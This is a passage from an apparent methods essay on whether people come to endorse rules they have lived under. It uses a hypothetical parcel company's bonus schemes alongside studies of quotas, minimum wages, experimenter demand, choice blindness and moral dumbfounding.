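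In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) studied 165 councils in one district of the state. Of these, 36 were reserved only in the 1998 election, 35 only in 2003, 20 in both and 74 in neither. The 36 councils reserved only in 1998 form a withdrawal group, because their villagers lived under a reserved post for five years and then under an open one.

This study measured attitudes as well as behavior. Villagers evaluated an imaginary leader from a description and a recorded speech. The leader was a man for half of the respondents and a woman for the rest, but the materials were otherwise identical. In villages that had never had a reserved post, men judged the male leader to be significantly more effective. This difference was absent in villages with a current or previous reservation, so men's better opinion of women's competence seems to have outlasted the rule. But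 both men and women still said that they liked female leaders less, and reservation had not changed this. One can't calculate a P for that dislike, because reservation had no initial effect on it.

Election results showed little change after a single reservation. In 2003, women became chief in 14 percent of the councils that had been reserved only in 1998, and in 16 percent of those that had never been reserved. These percentages represent only about 5 and 12 women. In 2008, in the six districts for which Beaman and colleagues had data, women won 18.5 percent of the open posts that had been reserved in the previous two elections, compared with 11 percent of those that had never been reserved. Sitting chiefs of either sex rarely won again, so most of the gain probably came from women who were not sitting chiefs.

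A single reservation had a much larger effect in Mumbai. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, found that a woman was about five times as likely to win a seat if it had been reserved for women at the previous election. This measures only behavior. Voters may have changed their minds about women, but parties may also have found more women willing to run, or the women elected under the quota may have become well known. By contrast, Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, found that candidates from the "scheduled castes", an official category of disadvantaged groups, were no more likely to win after a quota had ended than if there had never been one.

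The largest test of women's quotas produced a much less encouraging result than the one in Mumbai. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, followed more than 25,000 rural councils in two other states through four elections. In Rajasthan, an earlier reservation had either no effect or a slightly negative effect on women's later chances of winning. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised their chances by 1 to 4 percentage points, from a base of 15 to 19 percent. Repeated reservations did not produce a larger effect. This study also measured election results rather than voters' attitudes.

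A telephone survey of about 1,000 council heads in Rajasthan suggests that many villagers had never experienced female leadership, so we can't conclude that they got used to it and then quickly lost the habit. Only 9 percent of calls to heads in posts reserved for women reached the elected woman, while male relatives answered 85 percent. In open posts, 76 percent of calls reached the elected head. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood argue that voters who deal with a woman's husband or son cannot learn anything about how she governs. Researchers studying withdrawal should therefore check that people lived under the rule, or they may mistake a lack of exposure for a loss of habit.

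None of these results directly measures whether people endorse the quota. A villager may come to respect female chiefs and still resent a law that forces him to elect one. A voter who thinks quotas are fair may also prefer a male candidate once the seat is no longer reserved for women.

### Stockholm and the German minimum wage

From January to July 2006, Stockholm allocated road space by price, charging drivers to cross into or out of the city center. In a referendum that September, a small majority of the city's voters favored the charge, and it returned in 2007. The vote measured stated approval of the rule after its withdrawal, not just behavior under it. But nobody had randomly divided residents into a group with the charge and a group without it, so there is no tracking effect from which to calculate P. Those who voted yes may have become used to the charge, or they may have noticed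 how much it reduced traffic and wanted that reduction again.

Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015 and did not withdraw it, so the reform provides evidence about introducing a rule but not about withdrawing one. *Great expectations* (Fedorets and Shupe, 2021) used national survey data on the reservation wages of people without jobs, meaning the lowest wages they would accept. It compared regions where the reform affected many workers with regions where it affected few, before and after its introduction. During the first two years, reservation wages rose by about 16 percent at the 10th percentile, the level below which the lowest tenth of answers fall, and by 9 to 15 percent at the 20th. They did not change at higher percentiles. In the Zurich laboratory, by comparison, the mean reservation wage had risen by more than half.

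By the third year, the German increase was indistinguishable from zero, although the minimum wage was still in force. Fedorets and Shupe suggest that job seekers learned from the market, since those at the low end who raised their demands became less likely to find work. If an effect is already fading when researchers withdraw a rule, they will blame the withdrawal for a decline that would have happened anyway. The parcel company could guard against this by letting some teams keep their bonus rule throughout. If the gap among those teams also fell from 40 points to 16, abolishing the bonus elsewhere would have made no difference.

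The survey answers about wages did not measure people's views of the reform, so a job seeker could fully support the minimum wage and still lower her own wage demands after a year of rejections. Schröder and Fedorets examined views of the reform separately in *Economic Aspects of Subjective Attitudes towards the German Minimum-Wage Reform*, using representative surveys from 2015 and 2016. They found widespread public support, and people's economic circumstances and political leanings explained only a small part of the differences in their views.

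### What fading and persistence can mean

If the parcel company has avoided all these problems and the gap closes within a week of the bonus ending, this suggests that workers approved of whatever rule was in force. They may have wanted to agree with their employer, or equal shares may have seemed right only while everyone around them divided bonuses that way. A gap that closes over several months is more ambiguous, because workers have had time to get used to having no bonus. The company should measure support more than once, for example after a week, two months and a year.

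Rapid fading does not prove that the endorsement was unreflective, though. A worker might think equal shares are fair among people who help each other, and might have seen her teammates help each other while they shared a bonus. If they stop helping once the bonus is gone, her reason for endorsing equal shares no longer applies to them, and she may change her answer. Researchers could check for this by asking workers about a team of strangers and specifying whether its members help each other.

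Persistence is harder to interpret because it can come from either conviction or habit. Two packers might still divide a stranger's bonus equally a year after their company abolished equal bonuses. One worked out that the number of parcels a person packs depends mostly on which shelves they are assigned to, and concluded that unequal bonuses would mainly reward luck. The other divides money equally out of habit and has never thought about why. Both contribute to P in the same way. Waiting longer would not distinguish them, because a habit can last for decades. Offering more money for an unequal split would not either, because people will sometimes pay to keep a habit too.

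A third packer may have kept his opinion because he learned something, as the men in West Bengal may have learned that women could govern effectively. A high P therefore shows that an endorsement no longer depends on the rule, but not whether it now rests on reasons or habit. To find out, the company has to ask the packers why they divide the money as they do and see how they respond to a good argument against that division.

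## Excluding other explanations for the tracking effect

In the parcel company, drawing lots and questioning everyone afterwards showed that the assigned rule changed workers' answers by 40 points, but not why. Workers may have got used to their rule, but they may also like it because it pays them well, because they saw it work, or because they trust the managers who introduced it. They may believe that all their colleagues approve of it, or find reasons to like anything that already exists. Some may be telling the researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Each of these explanations makes at least one prediction that habituation does not, so researchers can test for it with an extra measurement or group.

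### Self-interest

Fast packers earn more under proportional shares, and slow packers earn more under equal shares. This alone cannot produce a tracking effect, because a fast packer who cares only about money will favor proportional shares whichever team the company puts her in. She would give the same answer in either group, so she does not contribute to the difference between them.

Self-interest does produce a tracking effect if people talk themselves into a rule once it pays them more. Suppose half of the packers are fast and half are slow, and half of each group would favor equal shares if self-interest didn't affect their opinions. In the equal-share teams, all the slow packers persuade themselves that equal shares are fair and the fast packers don't change their opinions, so 75 percent endorse equal shares. In the proportional teams, all the fast packers persuade themselves that proportional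 shares are fair and the slow packers don't change their opinions, so 25 percent endorse equal shares. T is then 50 points, even though nobody has got used to either rule.

The company can detect this by looking separately at the workers who lose money under their rule. In the example, half of the fast packers on equal-share teams endorse equal shares, the same proportion as at the start. If they had got used to the rule, their support would have risen even though it cost them money.

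Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, tested whether money distorts people's sense of fairness itself. Pairs of students stuffed letters into envelopes to earn money for a joint account. In one version, everyone completed ten letters, but Konow credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with only 25 to 45 cents. He told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. Spectators on a fixed fee gave the higher-rate member 50.8 percent of the money on average, whereas higher-rate members who divided the money themselves took 59.2 percent. Konow then unexpectedly asked these members to divide the earnings of two strangers, one of whom had the higher rate. They gave that stranger 55.8 percent, although they had nothing to gain. One participant explained the first decision by writing, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

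This is a problem for the parcel company, which also asks people with a stake in one rule to judge strangers. The packers gain nothing from their answers, but they may still hold a belief they adopted earlier because it suited them. Konow's evidence for this carryover is fairly modest, since it compares 36 people who had a stake with 24 who never did, and some of the 36 may have repeated their first division to look consistent. But the carryover may be stronger among the packers, who have had their stake for six months, than among his participants, who had theirs for less than an hour.

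The company can test for self-interest by focusing on packers close to the team average, since someone who packs exactly the average gets the same bonus under both rules. If T is still about 40 points among these packers, self-interest cannot explain much of it. The company should select them by their speed before the draw, because the rules may change how fast people work. It should also give both kinds of team the same total to share, or one group may like its rule only because they earned more under it.

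Researchers could also study people who work with a rule but are not paid under it. Suppose each warehouse has clerks on fixed salaries who calculate the packers' bonuses every month. After six months, the clerks know their warehouse's rule as well as anyone. Because the rule has never affected their own pay, a tracking effect among them would be hard to attribute to self-interest. Similarly, Herz and Taubinsky switched people's roles in Zurich to separate what participants had seen from what they had earned.

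### Learning that the rule works

If workers endorse their rule because they saw it work, people who see the same evidence without living under the rule should change their minds too.

The company could use its teams without a bonus to test the effect of information alone. At the end of the six months, it would give half of them a one-page summary of the equal-share teams' results, including output, pay, resignations and complaints. The other half would get the same summary for the proportional teams. Suppose 62 percent of the first half and 47 percent of the second then endorse equal shares. Information alone has produced a 15-point gap, which leaves about 25 of the original 40 points for other explanations.

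The 15-point estimate is probably too low, because people learn less from a page of figures than from working alongside others for six months. Sending the summaries every month would teach the readers more, but they might then get used to the rule themselves, since participants in Zurich seem to have adjusted their standards largely by watching what others received. A researcher could run both versions and treat the results as a range.

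The company can also show everyone the results of both rules and then repeat the fairness task. If the groups disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, their answers should move closer together. A gap that stays at 40 points would suggest that the difference in evidence was not the cause, although workers may trust their own experience more than a summary of someone else's.

Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll (2014), in *The Impact of Trial Runs on the Acceptability of Environmental Taxes*, studied how experience affects support for a policy that benefits the group. In their laboratory markets, trading harmed other participants. A tax on trading would have raised participants' combined earnings by discouraging harmful trades, but many people opposed it at first. A trial run of the tax before the vote increased support.

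Learning is a natural explanation for this, because participants could see the benefits in their own earnings. But a trial run also gives people time to get used to a tax, and someone who votes for a tax that raises her earnings may be thinking about money rather than fairness. The vote after Stockholm's congestion charge is ambiguous for the same reasons. Researchers could measure how much of the change came from information by having another group read the results of someone else's trial run before voting. Asking this group to vote on a tax for strangers would remove their own earnings from the decision.

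### Taking the rule as advice

Employees often assume that their managers know something they don't. If the company introduces equal shares, a new packer may conclude that experienced people consider them appropriate for this kind of work. Even a weak signal can have such an effect. Workers in Zurich raised their wage demands after hearing a guideline that nobody had to follow.

Since the company drew the rules by lot, it can truthfully tell half the teams in each group about the draw and tell the others only what their rule is. A worker who knows that her rule was chosen at random has no reason to take it as advice from management. If T is 40 points in the teams that don't know about the draw and 25 in the teams that do, deference to management explains roughly 15 points.

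This comparison has three weaknesses. Workers who hear about the draw also learn that the company considered another rule, which may prompt them to think about the alternatives. That would reduce T for reasons unrelated to authority. Some workers may accept the result because they consider a lottery a fair way to choose a rule, and a trusting worker could conclude that both rules are acceptable because management chose which two to include. Either response would keep T from falling in the teams that know about the draw.

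A further check is to ask workers at baseline how much they trust management. If workers are deferring to their managers, T should be large among those who trust management and close to zero among those who don't. Habituation predicts no such difference, because people can get used to a rule whatever they think of the person who imposed it.

### Believing that everyone approves

Someone on an equal-share team sees colleagues receive equal bonuses every month and hears few complaints, so she may conclude that nearly everyone approves. She may then come to approve herself, or keep her own opinion but report approval to avoid standing out.

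Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments on how the commonness of a behavior affects moral judgments. They varied how often participants saw others behave altruistically or selfishly. Participants judged both kinds of behavior as more moral when they were common than when they were rare. The finding about selfish behavior is more striking because it suggests that people can come to think better of conduct they would normally criticize just by seeing a lot of it.

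*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) later supported the same conclusion. In six studies with 2,671 participants in total, people read how common or uncommon various behaviors were, then updated both their beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgments. Time under a rule cannot explain the change, because participants only read about the behaviors and did not live among people who behaved that way.

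*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports a similar pattern in survey data from 31 countries. More than 35,000 people rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviors are, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behavior was more frequent tended to find it more justified. The pattern also held across the different behaviors rated by each person, so it does not just reflect some people choosing higher numbers for everything. But the survey cannot show which belief came first, since people who cheat on their taxes and see nothing wrong with it may assume that everyone does it.

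Researchers need to measure the two beliefs separately. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a widely used method for measuring beliefs about what others approve of. Participants rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, and earn money if their rating matches the one most other participants chose. This gives them a reason to report what they think the shared view is, even if they disagree with it.

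The parcel company would first have each worker divide the strangers' bonus in private, then pay her for correctly guessing how most colleagues divided it. If both groups guess that the company as a whole is evenly split, but their own views still differ by 40 points, perceived consensus cannot explain the difference. It might explain the difference if workers on equal-share teams think nearly everyone favors equal shares and those on proportional teams think hardly anyone does.

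The wording needs care because people easily confuse what is common with what is right. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". Their participants inferred what people ought to do from what people commonly do, and vice versa, and mixed up the two kinds of statement when recalling them. A worker asked "Is this how bonuses should be divided here?" could easily answer a question about how the company normally divides them.

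Even with good questions, a difference in the groups' guesses about their colleagues' views is only suggestive, because people may assume that others agree with them. The company can find out whether these guesses influence workers' own views by telling a random half of each group what share of the whole workforce endorses equal shares. If the groups' views move closer together among the workers who were told, but not among the rest, beliefs about colleagues were part of the reason the groups differed.

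### Justifying whatever exists

People may also approve of a rule simply because it exists. Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009) examined this tendency in four studies in *Inequality, Discrimination, and the Power of the Status Quo*. They strengthened participants' motivation to justify their political and social system, then described a feature of it, such as the distribution of political power, a policy for public funding, or the shortage of women in politics and business. Participants with the stronger motivation were more inclined to see the existing arrangement as the way things should be.

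In *The Existence Bias*, Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009) proposed that people need no special motivation to favor what already exists, because they treat existence itself as evidence that something is good. Across five studies, participants rated existing states of affairs more favorably than alternatives, and the effect extended to how attractive something looked and how good it tasted. People have little reason to defend a shape or a flavor, so these results suggest a mental shortcut rather than a wish to protect the social system.

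The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* reports that, across five follow-up studies, participants rated things more favorably the longer they had supposedly existed. In the first study, participants evaluated two university degree requirements. The researchers randomly presented one as current and the other as a proposed change, and also varied how long the current one had supposedly been in place. The results show that hearing a rule is old can affect how people rate it, even without any experience of the rule. In the parcel company, experience of the rule comes with knowledge of its age, because workers who have lived under equal shares for six months also know that the rule has lasted six months.

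*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that these reactions depend on how strongly a person resists change, and a reanalysis of earlier data found that the Americans who favored a long-standing practice were those who leaned more Republican. The company could measure resistance to change at baseline, but this would do little to rule out habituation, since people who dislike change may also form habits more quickly.

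Timing is a better guide to whether familiarity explains the effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) studied three real changes as they took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new restrictions on smoking in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump. In each case, people rationalized the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. They already knew the change was coming, and they had only a few days to get used to it once it began.

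Rationalization and habituation both lead people to endorse whichever rule they happen to get. But people can rationalize a rule as soon as it takes effect, before they have had time to get used to it. Rationalization therefore predicts a jump in endorsement at that point, while habituation predicts that endorsement grows the longer people live under the rule.

The company could question workers before it announces the rules, in the first week, and after six months. The first measurement has to come before the announcement because people may start to justify a rule as soon as they know it is coming. The company should ask different randomly chosen workers each time, so that nobody repeats a remembered answer. If T is already 40 points in the first week and stays there, habituation explains little of it. If T rises from 10 points in the first week to 40 after six months, time under the rule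 probably matters, although workers will also have learned more by then.

This is a problem for very short laboratory experiments. Participants in Kris-Stella Trump's anagram contest gave their answers within minutes, so the answers fit rationalization at least as well as habituation. A longer session would help only if the researchers also measured opinions near the beginning.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

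The packers know that someone is studying them. After six months of equal bonuses and a questionnaire about fairness, some may guess that the researchers hope to find support for equal shares, and oblige. Random assignment cannot prevent this, because the rule itself provides the hint. If E_A and E_B are the shares who would endorse equal shares without any such hint, and D_A and D_B are the changes caused by guessing, then

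observed T = (E_A − E_B) + (D_A − D_B)

The distortion cancels out if guessing what the researchers favor raises support for equal shares by the same amount in both groups. But if workers on equal-share teams think the researchers favor equal shares, and workers on proportional teams think the researchers favor proportional shares, D_A is positive and D_B is negative. Both errors then make T too large.

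De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed deliberately giving people much clearer hints and measuring how far their answers move. In the weak version, they told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In the strong version, they told participants that choosing more, or less, would be doing the researchers a favor. If these hints are stronger than any that people picked up on their own, the undistorted answer lies between the results from the two opposite hints.

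For the parcel company, the limits on the undistorted tracking effect are

E_A⁻ − E_B⁺ ≤ T ≤ E_A⁺ − E_B⁻

where the plus sign marks workers who received a hint in favor of equal shares and the minus sign marks workers who received a hint against them. Suppose the hints move support in the equal-share group between 67 and 73 percent and support in the proportional group between 27 and 33 percent. The lower limit is 67 − 33 = 34 points, and the upper limit is 73 − 27 = 46. Guessing alone could not explain a 40-point gap in that case.

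These figures are roughly what we would expect from the published results. De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people online. People given opposite weak hints differed in their answers by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and people given opposite strong hints by 0.6. (The standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people.) For a yes-or-no answer that 30 or 70 percent of people choose, these differences are about 6 and 27 percentage points. With strong hints, the company's limits would be about 13 and 67 points. A tracking effect of 40 points would stay above zero even with strong hints, but one of 10 points would do so only with weak hints. The conversion is rough, because the tasks included dividing money, investing and working, but not rating the fairness of a rule that people had lived under.

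Responses to weak hints varied by task: the difference was close to zero for unpaid work and 0.29 standard deviations for people deciding how much to return to someone who had trusted them with money. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that, in their paid work task, pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants as a 20 percent increase in the pay incentive. Online workers had little to lose by disappointing a researcher they would never meet, but packers may believe their manager will see their answers. The company should therefore have an outside organization collect the answers and tell packers that managers will see only totals.

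The method depends on two assumptions that could fail in the company. The first is that people tend to follow a hint. Workers in a pay dispute may instead do the opposite of what they think management wants, and if enough of them do, the limits no longer contain the true effect. The second is that the deliberate hint is stronger than the hints people have already received. One sentence on a questionnaire could easily be weaker than six months of posters praising equal shares, and the weak limits would then be too narrow.

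It is also debatable whether the company should remove every effect of this kind. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that people outside the laboratory also respond to what an employer seems to want. A researcher studying how workers come to approve of company rules may want to keep the employer's influence and remove only the research team's.

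Researchers can also hide the connection between the rule and the questions. Some weeks later, a polling organization could survey the packers about working life and include the fairness task among questions about commuting and holidays. Online workers could receive the task as a new job from a different employer. If the gap is 40 points in the company's questionnaire and 38 in the polling organization's survey, workers were probably not answering to please anyone.

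A gap that disappears in the unrelated survey is harder to interpret. The workers may have been trying to please the company, or they may sincerely consider equal shares fair at work and not think of applying them elsewhere. Describing the strangers as packers in both surveys would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers should also tell the workers afterwards that the surveys were connected and let them withdraw their answers, since they couldn't consent to a link they didn't know about.

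### Choosing a measure of endorsement

Some of these explanations threaten one measure more than another. Researchers have mostly used four measures, and none of them rules out all of the explanations.

Only stated ratings measure views of fairness directly. But workers give up nothing by stating a rating, so they can easily adjust it to please a researcher or fit in with colleagues. Ratings also depend heavily on exactly what people are rating. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) asked Americans about a Black employee who did not work hard for a promotion that racial discrimination had put out of reach. Although 81 percent considered the circumstances unfair, 96 percent considered the unequal outcome fair. Workers asked whether "the situation" is fair could give either answer, so the company should ask separately about the rule, the payments it produces and the way the company chose it.

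Acceptance thresholds, such as the reservation wages in Zurich, are harder to fake because refusing an offer costs money, but they may reflect disappointment or hope of a better offer. They also measure the smallest payment a person will take, which is a poor guide to the fairness rule that person favors. A fast packer and a slow one might both refuse any offer below $200 but disagree about how to divide a team's bonus.

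Asking spectators to divide money between other people comes closest to showing which fairness rule they would apply. Andre had about 9,000 Americans divide money between two workers and carried out a random selection of their decisions, so the choices had real consequences. By chance, one worker earned 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents. Workers who knew they had the high rate completed about three times as many tasks as those who knew they had the low rate. Yet spectators rewarded effort in the same way whether or not the workers had known their rates, so they did not compensate the low-rate worker for having less reason to work hard.

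People dividing money between workers compensated the one on the lower rate, on average, once Andre told them reliably that he or she would have done more at the higher rate. They changed their divisions even though the workers had done nothing different. Two packers with the same principles could therefore divide a bonus between strangers differently because one assumes that slow people are lazy and the other assumes that they got the worst shelves. The company should tell everyone why the strangers' output differs.

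Counting only equal divisions would also miss people who hold other views of fairness. Andre's statistical model, fitted to the decisions of spectators who knew what the workers would have done under equal conditions, classified 15 percent of people as favoring equal payment in all cases and 16 percent as accepting any inequality. Another 40 percent rewarded what workers had actually done, and 28 percent rewarded what they would have done under equal conditions. Someone who accepts any inequality leaves the money where it is, so the company should start the task with an undivided sum. Otherwise it can't distinguish a worker who approves of the existing payments from one who didn't bother to change them.

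Even the layout of the form can change how people divide money. In another part of Konow's experiment, both people earned the same rate but completed different numbers of letters. When the form listed each person's earnings separately, 46 percent of spectators divided the money exactly in proportion to the letters. When it listed only the total earnings and each person's number of letters, 79 percent of a new group did so. Konow suspected that the first group avoided copying the listed amounts because that was the obvious choice. This difference is nearly as large as the company's tracking effect, so both groups need identical forms.

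Votes for the next rule are useful because they concern a rule, not a single payment. But they bring back self-interest, since workers will live under whichever rule wins. A fast packer can consider equal shares fair and still vote for proportional ones. Votes also reflect predictions about which rule will keep the team productive. In a large group, a worker also knows that her vote will probably not change the result. Asking people to vote on the rule for a distant warehouse removes the self-interest. If one randomly chosen ballot decides the result, each vote has the same chance of being decisive.

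For the parcel company, the spectator division is probably the best main measure, because it shows which rule a worker applies when she has nothing to gain from her answer. A vote on another warehouse's rule would be a useful second measure. If the groups' ratings differ by 40 points but their divisions and votes match, the rule has probably changed how people talk about fairness more than what they would do about it.

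The table lists a distinctive prediction of each rival explanation and the test for it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Workers who gain from their rule come to endorse it, while those who lose do not | Equalize total bonuses, compare workers who earn about the same under either rule, and add people who apply the rule without being paid under it |
| Learning | People who only see the results change their views too | Give the results to people who have not lived under either rule |
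| Authority | The gap shrinks when workers know that a draw decided their rule | Tell half of the teams in each group about the draw |
| Perceived consensus | The groups have different beliefs about what colleagues approve of, and their own views converge when they learn the true figure | Measure personal views separately, pay for correct guesses about colleagues, and tell half of each group the real level of support |
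| Rationalization | The gap appears as soon as the rule starts and needs no further time to develop | Measure opinions before the announcement, in the first week and after six months |
| Demand effects | The gap changes with hints about the expected answer and shrinks in a survey that seems unrelated | Give hints in both directions to calculate limits for T, and repeat the task in a survey presented as unrelated |

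## Testing whether people's reasons survive counterarguments

Suppose the parcel company has ruled out the rival explanations and a 40-point gap remains. To find out how much of the gap depends on workers not having thought about the rules, the company can give everyone the arguments for and against each rule and see how much the groups still disagree.

Each worker privately completes the usual fairness task and then explains her division. Next, she reads four short arguments of equal length, in random order:

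- For equal shares: how much a person packs depends partly on which shelves she gets.
- Against equal shares: someone who packs twice as much gets nothing extra for it.
- For proportional shares: people who need more money can earn it by packing more.
- Against proportional shares: packers who stop to help a colleague lose money.

She replies to the argument she finds hardest to answer, then divides a bonus among four new strangers. The company repeats the task a month later, because people may accept an argument at first and soon forget it.

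Every worker reads all four arguments, whichever rule she has worked under. If each group read only objections to its own rule, the company would be pushing the groups toward each other, and the gap between them might close however good their original reasons were. The company should also show everyone the results of both rules before the first task. Otherwise the arguments may change workers' minds by teaching them how the rules work in practice rather than by making them reflect on their reasons.

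Half of the workers under each rule, chosen at random, spend the same amount of time on something unrelated, such as how to reduce packaging waste. They also give reasons, read arguments and write a reply, and they do the fairness task at the same times as the others. Their answers show how much the gap changes just because people repeat the task or get tired. All the workers take part individually, since someone sitting with her team may go along with the majority. (Group discussion before a rule takes effect is a different treatment, with effects of its own.)

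### Calculating the gap share

The gap share after arguments is

C = T_post / T_pre

where T_pre and T_post are the tracking effects before and after the session. The following results are invented, and each cell shows support for equal shares in the equal-share group minus support in the proportional-share group:

| Session | Before | Same day | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments about bonus rules | 70 − 30 = 40 | 62 − 38 = 24 | 65 − 37 = 28 |
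| Packaging waste | 70 − 30 = 40 | 68 − 32 = 36 | 67 − 32 = 35 |

C is 24/40, or 0.6, on the day of the arguments and 0.7 a month later. But the gap also shrank a little among those who discussed packaging, so the arguments account for only 12 of the 16 points lost on the day, and for 7 of the points lost after a month.

The gap between the two groups' views is more informative than how well anyone argues, because the lottery made the groups alike except for the rule they lived under. If hearing the same four arguments narrows the gap, at least one group had probably not considered something in them. A worker who had already weighed an objection has little reason to change her mind when she hears it again.

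Arguments can also persuade people without changing the gap between groups. If support for equal shares rises from 70 to 80 percent in one group and from 30 to 40 percent in the other, C is 1. Many workers have changed their minds, but living under different rules still makes as much difference as before.

A low C can be misleading too. If the arguments for equal shares are much better written than the others, support might rise to 95 percent in one group and 90 in the other. C would then be 0.125, mainly because almost everyone now endorses equal shares, which leaves little room for a difference. The company can try out the arguments on some of the workers who never had a bonus, 60 percent of whom endorsed equal shares. If the arguments change that figure a lot, one side's arguments need rewriting.

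Confusion also narrows the gap between the groups. If half of the workers in each group get confused and answer at random, support moves to 60 and 40 percent, and C is 0.5 even though nobody has reconsidered the rules. To detect this, the company could add a case in which all four strangers packed the same number of parcels. Both rules then imply an equal split, so a worker who divides the money unevenly may not be paying attention.

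### Defending answers they never gave

A packer who can explain clearly why equal shares are fair may not have thought about it, so looking at the reasons themselves may not be the simpler test it seems. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose, give grounds for this doubt.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. The researchers then asked them to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. But the original statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which had stuck to the back of the clipboard when the page turned. This exposed new versions of the statements, and two of the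 three that participants read out now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme opinions noticed the reversals more often, but they still missed about a third of them even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

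Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the researchers had reversed, and estimated each speaker's position on the same scale. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the ratings people had really given and at 0.71 with the reversed ones. The reasons people improvised for a false answer therefore matched it at least as well as their other reasons matched their real answers. A rater scoring the packers' explanations for clarity could easily give high marks to someone who had just made up her reasons.

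The experiment by Hall and colleagues shows that a good explanation for a view is weak evidence that the person had thought about it earlier. It does not show that people improvise all their reasons, since participants caught nearly half of the reversals. The packers' situation also differs from the participants', because packers know which rule they have lived under and nobody is altering their answers.

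Another problem is that giving reasons can change what people think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had people at a Swedish university rate political statements on a tablet that moved some of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed the answers they saw, while the other half also explained them. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

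Participants accepted about half of the false answers in both the first experiment (140 people) and the second (232 people). Across the two experiments, people who accepted a false answer and only confirmed it had moved about 20 points toward it on a 100-point scale by the second rating, while those who also explained it had moved about 30. A week later, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. In the second experiment, 47 percent of the accepted reversals left people on the opposite side of the scale from where they began, compared with 17 percent of the answers the researchers had not altered.

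The evidence that false feedback changes opinions is stronger than the evidence that explaining adds to the effect. Strandberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to explain or confirm, but the comparison of 30 points with 20 includes only those who accepted the false answer. People who had to explain corrected about 55 percent of the false answers, compared with 45 percent for those who only confirmed, so the explainers who still accepted them may have had weaker opinions to begin with. When the analysis included all the false answers, corrected or not, explaining made no significant difference in either experiment. The time people spent explaining an accepted answer also didn't predict how far their opinions moved.

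If explaining an opinion strengthens it, asking workers for their reasons before the counterarguments may make C too high. Equal-share workers would mostly argue for equal shares and proportional-share workers for proportional shares, so each group would become more attached to its own rule just before reading the counterarguments. The company can check this by having a random half of the workers read the counterarguments without first explaining their division. If C is 0.6 among those who gave reasons and 0.45 among those who did not, giving reasons preserved 6 points of the original 40-point gap.

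This check doesn't cover the reply that workers write later. Strandberg and colleagues found that even people who eventually corrected a false answer had moved further toward it the longer they spent on it. They suspect that these people often began to defend the answer before they realized it was wrong. A packer who writes a long defense of equal shares might similarly persuade herself to favor them. The company could therefore let some workers read the arguments without replying.

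### Keeping a judgment without reasons

Other experiments have found that some people keep a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named this state in *Moral dumbfounding*. They interviewed about 30 American students, who heard stories including one about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students condemned the siblings, an interviewer playing devil's advocate pointed out that nobody had been harmed. At first 20 percent of the students called the act acceptable, and 32 percent did by the end. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was.

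Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some of these students seemed flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that the act was just wrong. A packer could likewise admit that she has no answer to the four arguments and still divide the money as before. If most packers did this, C would be close to 1 even though few of them had any reasons.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an explanation close to habituation. In this theory, people learn to classify actions as right or wrong by doing so repeatedly, until it becomes automatic. They get plenty of practice at condemning incest, but because they rarely discuss taboos, they get almost none at explaining why it is wrong. Splitting a bonus equally might become a habit in the same way if everyone in a team takes it for granted. Teams that argue about their bonus every month would get much more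 practice at giving reasons.

But someone who stops giving reasons may still have them. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never believed the story's claim that no one was harmed. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer. The average rating was 25, and it was 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

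Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. These students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. None of those who heard the counterargument changed their judgment, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen students chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the earlier standard.

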